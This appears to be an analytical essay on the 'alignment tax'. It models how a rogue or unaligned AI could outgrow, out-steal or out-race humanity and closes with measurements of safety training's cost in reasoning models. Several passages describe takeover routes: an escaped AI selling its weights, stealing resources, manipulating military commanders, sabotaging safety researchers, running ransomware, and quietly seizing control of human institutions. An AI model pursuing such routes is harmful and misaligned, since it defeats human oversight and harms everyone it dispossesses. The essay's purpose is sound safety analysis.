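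The starting ratio enters the formula only through its logarithm, so increasing it has a limited effect on how long a lead lasts. With a 10% rate tax, a lead of 100 to 1 lasts 66 doublings and a lead of a million to 1 lasts 199, so a lead ten thousand times as large lasts only three times as long. Xu and Shulman were right that a small tax can't overturn such leads quickly, but it can if growth continues for long enough.

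Xu and Shulman mainly concluded that the fund's initial lead is probably much smaller than it appears. An employee who knows the fund's trading strategies can sell that knowledge to other funds, so they thought it might be worth closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. If the fund starts with 9 times the employee's resources rather than 10,000 times, an employee who earns 10% a year against the fund's 5% needs 47 years to catch up, down from 198.

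Alice would be in a similar position, because its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, are valuable property. Xu and Shulman estimated that a rival company, Beta, might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion for them. They assumed that a monopoly on the technology is worth one to three times the trillion dollars Alice cost to train, that Beta's entry halves the available profits, and that Beta gets 10% to 50% of the market. However, multiplying these assumptions together gives an upper figure of only $750 billion.

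Ben Pace, another commenter, doubted that profits would only halve, because two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches the cost of production. Xu agreed that he wasn't sure what would happen. Even a large error here has a limited effect on the growth model. A tenfold mistake about Alice's starting wealth moves the date of parity by 23 years if the gap is ten percentage points a year, and by 230 years if it is one point.

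### What the model assumes

The odds formula assumes that both sides grow at steady rates, reinvest everything, don't steal or destroy each other's resources, and don't trade with each other. Violating some of these assumptions makes the formula much less accurate than violating others does.

The growth rates don't have to be steady. The change in the odds depends on the total of the yearly gaps, so a gap of ten points for ten years followed by no gap for ninety has the same effect as a gap of one point for a century. The model works less well if the gap depends on the shares themselves. For instance, an unaligned side might grow quickly while it is small enough for others to ignore and slow down once it attracts attention, or it might grow faster as it gets larger if there are increasing returns to scale.

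Occasional disasters can reverse the gap in growth rates. Lo and Zhao assume that systems in the same lineage may all fail together and that humans may choose which ones to restore. As an invented example, suppose an unaligned lineage grows by 20% in ordinary years and an aligned one by 18%, and each suffers a shared failure every tenth year. If nobody helps the unaligned lineage and it loses 90% of its resources in the failure, it ends the decade about half as large as it began. If people rescue enough of the aligned lineage to limit its loss to 50%, it more than doubles over the decade. This advantage depends on people identifying the aligned systems correctly and on AI systems continuing to need human help. Lo and Zhao find that it can disappear as AI systems learn to restore themselves, or as their numbers outgrow the limited supply of human help.

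People probably won't reinvest all their returns, because they want to use some of their wealth. If both sides earn 20% a year and humans spend a tenth of their returns, their holdings grow at 18%. If humans start with 99 times as much as the unaligned side, which reinvests everything, the unaligned side catches up in about 273 years, even with no alignment tax. Humans who instead spend a tenth of their wealth once, and then save at the same rate as the unaligned side, pay only a level tax. This suggests that people's patience could matter as much as the quality of their AI, at least if unaligned systems save everything.

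Hoagy noted that a fund can also grow much faster than its returns would allow when investors trust it with their savings, and gave the asset manager BlackRock as an example. Hoagy suggested looking at how large passive funds came to manage trillions of dollars with, as far as Hoagy knew, only a small advantage in price and none in strategy. If customers and investors trusted one AI more, whether aligned or unaligned, it could gain on the other side faster than a comparison of returns on capital would predict.

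The effect of trade on the odds depends on how the two sides divide the gains. If a deal makes each side 1% richer, the odds stay at 99 to 1. If each side instead gains an equal amount, say 1% of the original total, the odds fall to 100 to 2, about half what they were. Refusing to trade would hurt the unaligned side more, since it would have to rely on its own 1% of the world's resources. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies refusals of this kind in a model where natural selection acts on the preferences of AI agents. Selfish mutants that give humans less rapidly displace agents that are simply altruistic towards humans. The paper also considers agents that share and trade only with others who share, and stricter agents that trade only with those who follow the same rule. Such rules could reduce the gap by putting selfish agents at a disadvantage, though they require agents to know who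 shares.

The strongest objections to Xu and Shulman's post concerned its assumption about theft and destruction. Donald Hobson argued that "resources" is a poor abstraction for such a contest, because a company's money and equipment can be stolen, or can remain in its name while somebody else controls their use. The same is true of military strength if an AI system can use one carefully written message to get commanders to aim their missiles at targets it chooses. He also thought that taking over the world might depend on being first to build something like self-replicating nanotechnology, which might need more insight than equipment.

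Kokotajlo agreed with Hobson and cited the conquistadors as a natural experiment in how much a few people with certain advantages can take from many. Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque came from the same small part of the world within one generation, so he did not think their conquests could all be luck. He also pointed out that Alpha would still rely on its own copy of Alice, which might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans. Perhaps no amount of money, he added, could make that copy work fully for Alpha. The escaped copy could try to raise its opponent's alignment tax by neutralizing important safety researchers, or cause a global catastrophe that left both sides with little.

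A single theft can change shares of resources as much as centuries of slower growth. If the unaligned side steals a tenth of the aligned side's resources, the odds fall from 99 to about 8, because the theft adds to one side what it takes from the other. A growth gap of one percentage point would take about 250 years to have the same effect. If the unaligned side destroyed that tenth instead, the odds would change only as much as they would in about ten years of the same growth gap. The aligned side could also use force, and with 99% of the resources it might be able to seize the remaining 1%. Hobson and Kokotajlo doubted that the larger side would win such a fight just because it was larger. The odds formula can't predict who would win because it assumes there is no fight.

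## Delay, accelerating growth and the end of growth

The odds formula describes two sides that start together and grow at steady rates. But an aligned side may start late, for instance because its developers pause for safety work while a rival continues. Growth may also speed up as economies get larger, and it must eventually end.

### Starting late

Suppose the aligned side's resources stand still for a time d while the rival's resources double every D. The rival doubles d/D times during the delay, so

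odds after the delay = starting odds ÷ 2^(d/D)

If the delay lasts a year and the rival doubles every four months, the odds fall from 99 to about 12.4, and humanity's share from 99% to 92.5%. These values are illustrative, since no economy has grown that fast. According to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and physical capital might double about once a year after AGI arrives. A year's delay would leave humans with 98% if the rival doubled every year, and would hardly change their share if it doubled every 30 years.

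If both sides grow at the same rate after the delay, the odds stay constant, so a single delay has the same lasting effect as a level tax. The formula overstates the loss if the aligned side keeps growing during the delay. If it doubles once while its rival doubles three times, the odds fall only by a factor of four, and humans keep 96%.

Forethought considers it plausible that, near the limits of technology, both AI labour and physical infrastructure could double within weeks. If humanity stopped growing for a three-month safety review while a rival doubled every week, the rival would double 13 times and humanity's share would drop from 99% to about 1%.

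Recurring delays are worse still when progress is accelerating. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies what happens when AI systems help build better AI systems. He calls the time that one round of this loop takes the generation time. One of his examples is Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which AI does the research that doubles computer speeds, and each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and so on, so in the model infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

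Suppose an aligned side follows the same schedule but adds a three-month safety check to every doubling. After three years and nine months, the rival has completed four doublings and the aligned side two. The rival's next doubling will take about six weeks, but the aligned side can never double in less than three months.

Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because each kind of improvement probably needs some minimum amount of time. Such a minimum would stop the rival's acceleration, but that might not be enough for the aligned side to compete. If the rival's minimum is one month, the three-month check makes every aligned generation take four months. The aligned side then progresses at a quarter of its rival's speed, a rate tax of 75%. The same check was a rate tax of only 11% at the beginning, when a generation took two years.

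### When larger economies grow faster

Acceleration can also help the aligned side, if growth speeds up with a side's own size. The usual reason to expect this, given in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, is that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double faster. Ord cites Kremer (1993), who found that growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to the human population at the time.

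Let A be the aligned side's resources, U the unaligned side's, and b the strength of these increasing returns. Without a tax, a side of size S grows at a rate g × S^b, where g is the same for everyone. If b is zero, size makes no difference. If b is 1, as in Kremer's finding, a side that is twice as large grows twice as fast. The aligned side pays a rate tax T, so the two growth rates are

aligned: (1 − T) × g × A^b

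unaligned: g × U^b

The aligned side gains ground when the first is greater than the second. Dividing both by g × A^b gives the condition

1 − T > (U/A)^b

With odds of 99 and b at only 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.63, so humans can face a rate tax of up to 37% and still outgrow the unaligned AI. Under steady growth, by contrast, they would eventually lose their majority with any rate tax.

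The table gives the largest rate tax at which the aligned side still gains ground.

| Odds | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 12.4 to 1 | 22% | 72% | 92% |
| 2 to 1 | 7% | 29% | 50% |
| 1 to 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row shows the position after the one-year delay calculated above. Delay therefore reduces both humanity's share and the largest rate tax that humans can bear afterwards.

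The condition also creates a tipping point. If the aligned side meets it, its lead grows and the condition becomes easier to meet, and falling short has the opposite effect. With b at 0.1 and a rate tax of 10%, the aligned side reaches the tipping point at odds of about 2.9 to 1 in its favor. Once the rival is larger, (U/A)^b is greater than 1, and even a tax of zero is too high. Against a rival twice its size, the aligned side would have to be 7% more productive to keep its share from falling.

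The value of b is hard to estimate in practice. In one model of AI research that Ord discusses, b equals λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is larger than λ, b is negative and being larger is a disadvantage. However, the model describes the efficiency of AI systems, which is only part of what a side owns. Much of the historical evidence concerns the world economy as a whole, where ideas could spread between countries, so it is weaker evidence that one side would benefit from its own size.

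### Divided humans and shared technology

Under increasing returns, the worst way for humans to organize is to split into 99 groups, as in Taylor's argument. If the groups do not pool their research, each has odds of 1 to 1 against the AI, and any rate tax makes the group fall behind. As the AI becomes larger than each group, it also grows faster.

Humans could, however, split into several blocs that each outgrow the AI. With b at 0.1 and a 10% rate tax, a bloc needs only 2.9 times the AI's resources to outgrow it, so there could be as many as 34 equal blocs. A 20% tax would reduce the maximum to ten.

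Unaligned AI systems might still coordinate more easily than humans, but Christiano thought that people who want flexible influence had decent ways to cooperate. They could hold lotteries that concentrate influence in a few hands, or divide what a coalition produces and bargain later about its use. They could also keep a right to vote down certain uses. He expected these arrangements to work best among people who trust one another or want roughly similar things.

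The advantage of size also disappears if technology spreads to everyone. Each side's growth then depends on both sides' research, so A^b and U^b both become (A + U)^b and cancel out. Growth may still accelerate, but the aligned side grows at (1 − T) times its rival's rate, and its odds fall with every doubling, as they did without increasing returns.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

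Forethought's essay applies the same reasoning to countries, and its author describes the conclusions as speculative and lightly held. In the basic model, which sets b to 1, the country that starts out largest eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output if countries neither trade nor copy one another. The essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

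Trade makes it harder for one country to win by outgrowing the others. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to win this way. Forethought thinks the United States might get there by leading in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Multiplying the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives a share of 73%, though a 25% share cannot itself rise eightfold.

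No country makes everything it needs, so leaving world trade would be expensive. In one of Forethought's examples, output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere. This is a level tax on both sides, so the leader keeps its majority of world output and can still outgrow the others. The leader might also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a better deal.

Forethought considers the spread of technology a much stronger objection. A leader must make discoveries that followers can copy, as China and Japan did during their decades of rapid growth. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance against computing power, made similar systems easier to build. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, so many of the new machines would be built abroad, where they would build more. Forethought concludes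 that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that secrecy would become easier if a country got far enough ahead, because AI systems would do all the sensitive work and no human would know anything worth leaking. Even a small nation might then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months. This assumes that the AI systems keep the secrets they are told to keep, which is one of the things in doubt in a contest with unaligned AI. The aligned side would also have the most to lose from leaks, because it does most of the research.

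Increasing returns can also give members of a majority a reason to split. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the rest of the bloc. Forethought suggests that people who foresee this second split might refuse to join the first bloc. A shared ideology, a binding agreement or a government could hold the bloc together, and a common fear of unaligned AI might too.

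An appendix covers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while everyone else has $400 trillion. If its capital doubles every month for nine months, it ends up with $512 trillion. In the delay formula, the rest of the world has a delay tax of nine months with a doubling time of one month, which is enough for the company to overcome a 400-to-1 disadvantage. With a doubling time of one year, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought first thought such fast doubling unlikely, but later added that it seemed more plausible if AI had already improved its own software very rapidly. An unaligned AI system in the company's position could make the same calculation.

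### What brings growth to an end

None of these models can hold forever. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that accelerating growth typically slows long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Ord describes how this might happen with AI research. Growth starts at the pace of human researchers and speeds up as AI takes over their work. It then settles at a fast but steady rate once generation times stop falling, and levels off as AI systems approach some ceiling.

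Increasing returns help the larger side only while growth is accelerating. Once both sides reach the same maximum speed, extra size no longer makes either of them grow faster, and a rate tax reduces humanity's share again until growth stops. The level at which growth stops therefore matters as well as how fast growth is. Ord lists several possible limits, including the maximum performance of silicon chips or neural networks and a shortage of training data. Any of these could stop progress far below the physical limits.

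If a country is ahead only because it has better technology, Forethought expects others to catch up once there is nothing left to invent. An aligned side that falls behind in technology could recover in the same way, provided it still has enough resources to use what it learns. But nobody can catch up by copying technology if the leader has taken the land, minerals or sunlight.

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by claiming resources in space. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system or nearly all of it. People commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* raised the same question. One thought that whoever first began building a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun, would have a good chance of gaining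 a decisive advantage. Another was unsure whether settling the solar system would in itself give a first mover any advantage.

Beyond the solar system, distance limits growth. Settlers who spread outwards at a constant speed fill a volume that grows with the cube of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last. After 1,000 years of expansion the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. Once probes travel as fast as they can, reinvesting more does not help, and the final shares depend on who arrives first.

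### Decades of delay and the race to launch

Christiano did not think the date of colonization mattered much to the total. Settling space sooner gives people access to more resources, but astronomical events take millions of millennia, while human decisions shift the date only by decades. Ord (2020) estimated in *The precipice* that each year's delay loses only about one part in five billion of what is reachable, as the expansion of the universe moves galaxies permanently out of reach. A delay of fifty years would lose about one part in a hundred million, and it would take some 50 million years to lose 1%.

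These figures are for what all sides together can reach, and a rival could still take most of it. If two sides have equally fast probes and one launches 50 years earlier, it reaches every distant galaxy 50 years earlier. A 50-year delay barely reduces the total, but if settlers can hold what they claim, it could leave the later side with almost nothing outside the solar system.

Waiting can still pay if it produces faster probes. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated that a probe launched after a delay d arrives first over a distance L if

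L/v1 − L/v2 > d

where v1 is the speed of the earlier probe and v2 that of the later one. Over a billion light years, at close to the speed of light, a speed gain of one part in a billion is worth waiting a year for. Fifty years of reflection would therefore be affordable if they made probes faster by five parts in a hundred million. Nearby stars are a different matter. To win a race over 100 light years after a 50-year delay, a side whose rival travels at half the speed of light would have to travel at more than two thirds.

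Sandberg's simplest case favours a human majority even more than strategy-stealing does. If two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send the same probes to the same places, use its extra energy to make them faster, and get everything. Starting with 99% of resources could then be enough to win all of them. But interstellar dust and radiation may limit how fast any probe can safely travel. Once both sides reach that limit, extra energy no longer makes probes faster, and the outcome depends more on chance. The weaker side also has a reason to launch early and in secret.

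A richer side can lose by heading straight for its goal instead of gathering more resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival, which would have needed 361 years to get there directly, first collects resources from nearby stars and arrives after 214. To win, it has to collect for more than 7 years but less than 40. The richer group could have won by doing the same, so preparation is useful to both, but how long each should prepare depends partly on its competitor.

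The people who most want to think before acting may exceed those limits. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that less reflective or less cautious agents might have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on the talk worried that a race to launch space probes would put people who want to reflect more at a disadvantage.

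Flexible influence is a partial answer, because people could claim distant galaxies first and decide later what to do with them. It helps less if people need time to decide whether launching is safe. The commenter mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that might let someone with few resources destroy everything and might require safeguards wherever settlers go. Sandberg also warned that people cannot enforce coordination over such distances, so they would have to set any ground rules before the settlers lose contact.

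Carlsmith's most troubling rivals are "locusts", agents that want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A human-aligned AI could do the same, but that would destroy what its users wanted the galaxy for. Hanson had argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. Sandberg expected much less waste because, if probes cross very long distances in one jump, there are few generations for selection to act on, and the resources needed to reach top speed are tiny compared with the space they open up.

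The commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that conflict in space would favour defenders, and guessed that unrestrained locusts would therefore destroy about 20% of the future's expected value. Strong defences would protect human settlements from locusts, but they would also protect anything that unaligned AI systems had claimed while humans were still deciding whether to launch.

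## How large an alignment tax humanity's share can absorb

The growth model calculates humanity's final share of resources from a given alignment tax. It can also be run in reverse to find the largest tax that would leave humans with a chosen share.

Let n again be the number of times the unaligned side doubles its resources. Rearranging the odds formula gives

largest tolerable rate tax = log2(starting odds ÷ final odds) ÷ n

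The logarithm is the number of times the odds can halve before they reach the chosen minimum. If humanity's share falls from 99% to 90%, the odds fall from 99 to 9, a factor of 11, or about 3.5 halvings. Over 30 doublings by the rival, that decline allows a rate tax of 11.5%.

| Starting share | Share to keep | Halvings available | Largest tax, 10 doublings | Largest tax, 30 doublings | Largest tax, 100 doublings |
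|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 2.4 | 23.8% | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 3.5 | 34.6% | 11.5% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 50% | 6.6 | 66.3% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.6 | 15.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 50% | 3.2 | 31.7% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 55% | 0.3 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.6 | 5.8% | 1.9% | 0.6% |

The ratio of humanity's share to everyone else's halves slightly more times when humanity falls from 99% to 90% than when it falls from 90% to 50%. Humans who start with a 60% share can absorb very little, and a rate tax of 2% ends their majority within 30 doublings.

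It is hard to know which column to use. Thirty doublings multiply the rival's resources by about a billion, slightly less than the ratio of the Sun's total output to the sunlight that reaches Earth. People use only a small part of that sunlight today, so a contest over the solar system could easily last longer than 30 doublings. A hundred doublings would multiply the rival's resources by about 10^30, but distance would probably slow growth well before then, so the last column is a pessimistic case.

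### Adding up different taxes

Level taxes and delays use up the same halvings. If the aligned side loses a fraction L of its resources once, and also stands still for a time d while the rival doubles every D, then

halvings used = T × n + log2(1 ÷ (1 − L)) + d/D

where n now counts only the doublings after the delay. Suppose humans start at 99% and want to keep 90%, so they have about 3.5 halvings to spend. Losing half their resources once uses one of these and lowers the largest tolerable rate tax over 30 doublings from 11.5% to 8.2%. A year's delay against a rival that doubles every four months uses three, and lowers it to 1.5%. If both happen, humans end up with 86% even if they pay no rate tax.

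Humans can also use up halvings by spending on other things. Christiano considered a case in which unaligned AI spends all its resources on influencing the long-run future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The effective odds are then 9.9 to 1, and the AI gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. That uses up 3.3 halvings, nearly the whole allowance for staying above 90%. He thought this was probably a one-time advantage, which a majority could partly recover, for example by taxing savers. Dai found this too glib. He wasn't sure the advantage would come only once, and thought even a single loss of this kind could forfeit much of the universe's potential value, particularly if people would on reflection wish they had cared more about the long term.

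### Why half is a threshold

The 50% mark matters because of strategy-stealing itself, not because the odds formula changes there. Christiano pointed out that many strategies work by helping other people who share one's values, for instance by preferring to collaborate with them. Another group can adopt the same policy, but it will do as well only if its own values are at least as common. A majority can therefore steal a minority's strategies, but the reverse isn't always possible.

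Taylor's theorem has the same cut-off, guaranteeing nothing to a coalition with less than 50% of the players. Its guarantee of (k − 1)/k of the prize falls in steps because k must be a whole number greater than 1. A coalition with 75% of the players can secure three quarters of the prize, one with 70% two thirds, and one with 60% only half. If humanity's share fell from 60% to 51%, it would still be guaranteed half the prize, but a further fall to 49% would leave it with no guarantee.

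A majority may also be able to change the rules. Christiano imagined a parliament whose obscure procedures favour one set of values, so that the other side has no equivalent manoeuvres to copy. The disadvantaged side can escape this if it has kept the option of setting up a different parliament. He also suggested that a majority might agree to crush anyone who gains resources by methods that others refuse to use. If unaligned AI systems became the majority, they could use these powers against humans.

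The 50% figure assumes that each side wants one thing. Christiano's argument compares how common two sets of values are, so humans with 40% of resources could still have the advantage if three AI systems with unrelated aims held 20% each. Even with 99%, humans could be at a disadvantage if they split into 200 equal factions that want incompatible things. Each faction would have about half as much as an unaligned AI with 1%, and the AI's values would be the most common in the world. Humans would then need arrangements for cooperating across factions before their majority helped them much.

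### What a rogue AI would start with

The starting share is uncertain. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Christiano's post that humans would probably keep at least a 99% share if they had solved alignment, already held 99% and weren't fighting one another. But he was a little confused about how the world would reach that starting point. He usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and in those he expected the unaligned systems to get most of the resources. He thought humans could start with 99% if they had mostly solved alignment and someone still built an unaligned system, by accident or on purpose.

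One escaped system in a world of otherwise reliable AI would fit that description. In Xu and Shulman's story, the company Alpha starts with between 100 and a million times the resources of Alice, its rogue AI. By the formula above, Alpha could keep at least half of their combined resources over 30 doublings with a rate tax of up to 22% if it starts with 100 times Alice's resources, and up to 66% if it starts with a million times. On these figures, the alignment tax would indeed have to be very large for Alice to win.

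These leads don't include the value of Alice's weights. Xu and Shulman estimated that the weights would be worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the rival company Beta. They compared Alice's place in Alpha to Google Search's place in its parent company, Alphabet.

The top of this range is twice the $750 billion that Xu and Shulman's assumptions give, because it leaves out their assumption that profits halve when Beta enters the market. Leaving it out may be justified if Beta reaches customers whom Alpha could not. Xu and Shulman mentioned that Beta might operate in a country where export controls keep out Alpha's technology, or might already own robots and chip factories. But customers' loyalty to Alpha, laws against pirated intellectual property, and distrust of a rogue AI could hurt Beta.

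Pace objected that price competition could cut profits by far more than half. Xu replied that in theory the price should fall to the cost of producing one more unit, which is very low for software. He had looked briefly for evidence of what happens in practice and found none.

A price war would make Alice's weights less valuable to Beta, but it would also hurt Alpha. Suppose Beta pays Alice the full value of its business for the weights. If Beta takes 10% of the market, Alpha's odds against Alice are 9 to 1, and if Beta takes half, they are 1 to 1. These odds stay the same whether competition halves profits or nearly eliminates them. Alpha gains from a price war only if it has other wealth, although its customers gain from lower prices and may well be on the aligned side.

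So the intellectual property matters a great deal in a contest between Alice and Alpha alone. At 9 to 1, Alpha keeps its majority over 30 doublings only if its rate tax is below 10.6%, and at 1 to 1 any tax would leave it in the minority. The limit calculated for a lead of a million to 1 was 66%.

The rest of the world might side with Alpha, and it has far more money. If everyone else holds $400 trillion of physical capital, as in Forethought's example, and Alice holds $50 billion to $1.5 trillion, humans have between 267 and 8,000 times as much as Alice. Over 30 doublings, they could keep their majority with a rate tax of up to about 43% in the better case and 27% in the worse one.

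But Xu and Shulman did not expect the market for such systems to stay small compared with the world economy. Christiano, whom they quoted, argued that if a company can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world, somebody could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it. That earlier investor would have collected enormous profits for six months. Investors who anticipate this will bid up the price of computers and researchers until training a powerful model returns perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. The market for systems like Alice would then be a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and Alice's weights would be worth a small to moderate fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, humans start at 90%, and the middle rows of the table apply.

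This last step requires investors to foresee how valuable AGI will be and to find the money in time. If progress surprises them, the weights may sell for much less, but the sale price would then be a poor measure of what Alice could do with its abilities. Another commenter added that Alice doesn't need a lawful market, because it could break into companies' computers, encrypt their data and charge them to get it back.

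### Ownership and control

Hobson, who had warned about theft and decisive discoveries, thought the comparison between Alice and Alpha relied on three hidden assumptions: that an agent's resources are a well-defined quantity, that it can increase them only slowly by reinvesting, and that it can withstand sabotage by anyone much poorer. He called all of this "blatantly untrue".

Kokotajlo added that, unlike armies fighting over territory, the two sides would try to win in different ways. Alpha would have to obey laws and ethical rules that its escaped AI could ignore, though Alpha might find it easier to get a government to carry out military strikes. Controlling its own copy of Alice might also slow Alpha down, which he thought could be fatal in direct competition. Another commenter, ryan_b, suspected that adding everything up as "resources" hides how many different things decide such a contest.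 He did not think resources were irrelevant, however, and he called the idea of measuring an AI's power by its intellectual property clever.

People can lose control of their resources without anyone stealing them. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano described a person who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but nothing ever happens, and the person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold accountable. Christiano's default picture of failure was a world that gradually goes wrong in this way because AI systems do nearly all the important thinking and greatly outnumber people, for example by 100 billion to 10 billion. If those systems turned out to have other goals, they might take control of the means people could have used to give the work to anyone else.

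Ownership figures would not show a loss of control to unaligned AI systems. If humans own 99% of everything but unaligned systems control a tenth of that, the effective human share is 89%. This halves the ratio of human to unaligned AI control 3.6 times, about as much as a century in which unaligned systems' holdings grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster than humanity's. If unaligned systems control more than half of what humans own, humans have already lost their majority.

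Some of the earlier results survive these objections. Taylor's theorem isn't about wealth, and the rules of her game can include theft and sabotage, as long as the prize stays fixed and every player can steal or sabotage equally well. The opportunity to steal therefore doesn't favour the smaller side unless that side is better at stealing. A decisive discovery doesn't automatically favour the smaller side either. Suppose each party's chance of making the discovery first is proportional to the research it does. If the 99 human groups are each 10% less productive than the AI, the AI's chance rises from 1% to only 1.1%, and if they are half as productive, it rises to 2%. But if the most capable researcher always makes the discovery first, however small its budget, an AI with 1% of the world's resources could win every time.

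Xu and Shulman's revised view also holds up well, since theft and sabotage are further reasons to think that a rogue AI is more powerful than its wealth suggests. Their first argument does not, because a million-to-one lead in wealth doesn't guarantee that only a very large tax matters if the poorer side can steal from the richer side. The figures in the table apply only to resources that humans can defend and direct. They overstate the tax humanity can absorb if the unaligned side is better at taking resources than the aligned side is at keeping them, and they don't cover attacks, or threats of attack, that destroy resources for everyone.

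### Estimates of an acceptable loss

Researchers have rarely said how much efficiency they think humanity could give up. In his slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) wanted the aligned version of an AI system to be "nearly as efficient as the benchmark", meaning the unaligned system built from the same ingredients, but he gave no percentage. He warned that if researchers can't achieve this efficiency, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

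Christiano also gave no percentage for a tolerable tax in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*. He called competitiveness a key desideratum, and said that if no method could align arbitrarily sophisticated AI perfectly, he would want to know how large the remaining gap was. The 10% figure in that conversation is his estimate of how much worse the future is, in expectation, because people may fail to align AI, not a tolerable tax. He described the number as made up, and he told Filan it was 10% or 20%.

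Christiano suspected that society could cope if aligned AI were 10% more expensive, or maybe even twice as expensive, because people have some ability to coordinate and there are other safeguards. He still wanted researchers to aim for no extra cost, partly because he suspected that many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies would prove completely impractical.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the highest alignment tax Leike considers tolerable depends on how the model is used. It is perhaps less than 10% for a company selling a model, while alignment research could tolerate 10 or even 100 times the cost. None of these estimates covers all three parts of Kokotajlo's classification, because a system that is cheap enough may still arrive too late or be unable to do the work.

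How much growth would slow under Christiano's two figures depends on what fraction of the cost of growth is spent on AI. If that fraction is a fifth, doubling the price of AI makes growth 20% more expensive, so the same investment buys only 83% as much, a rate tax of about 17%. The table assumes that humans start with a 99% share, that both sides reinvest everything, and that the extra cost is permanent.

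| Extra cost of aligned AI | AI's part of the cost of growth | Rate tax | Human share after 30 doublings | Human share after 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One fifth | 2.0% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| 10% | All of it | 9.1% | 93.7% | 15.4% |
| 100% | One fifth | 16.7% | 75.6% | 0.1% |
| 100% | All of it | 50% | 0.3% | Practically zero |

An extra cost of 10% looks bearable in a fairly short contest. Twice the cost looks bearable only if AI is a small part of what growth requires, and even then not for long. This doesn't refute Christiano's guess, because he assumed people would coordinate to make up for the disadvantage, and the growth model includes no coordination.

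The tax may also change over time. In his slides, Christiano required the aligned version to stay nearly as efficient as the unaligned one while its ingredients improve. A tax that shrinks quickly enough does only limited damage. If a rate tax starts at 10% and falls by a twentieth of its current value with each doubling by the rival, it adds up to at most two halvings, and humans who start at 99% keep at least 96% however long growth continues. A tax that starts at 1% would look better to a developer who measured both at the beginning, but if it rises by a twentieth of its current value with each doubling, humans have about 11% left after 80 doublings.

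## What alignment costs in present AI systems

Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment slows growth, so every tax in the growth model is hypothetical. Researchers have measured a narrower tax, a performance tax in Leike's sense, by comparing a language model's scores on the same tasks with and without alignment training. The training in these experiments nearly always teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or to give the kinds of answers that people prefer.

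### The choice of baseline

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, made this comparison for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Their main test case was s1.1-32B, which its developers had made by training the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct to reason. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 safety examples, either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. DirectRefusal examples answer each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain examples reason at length before refusing. Accuracy below is averaged over two sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

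| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, the original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain training | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal training | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's accuracy by 7 points, and training with DirectRefusal lowered it by 31. The SafeChain version is still almost 16 points more accurate than the original chat model, so its alignment tax is negative when measured against that model.

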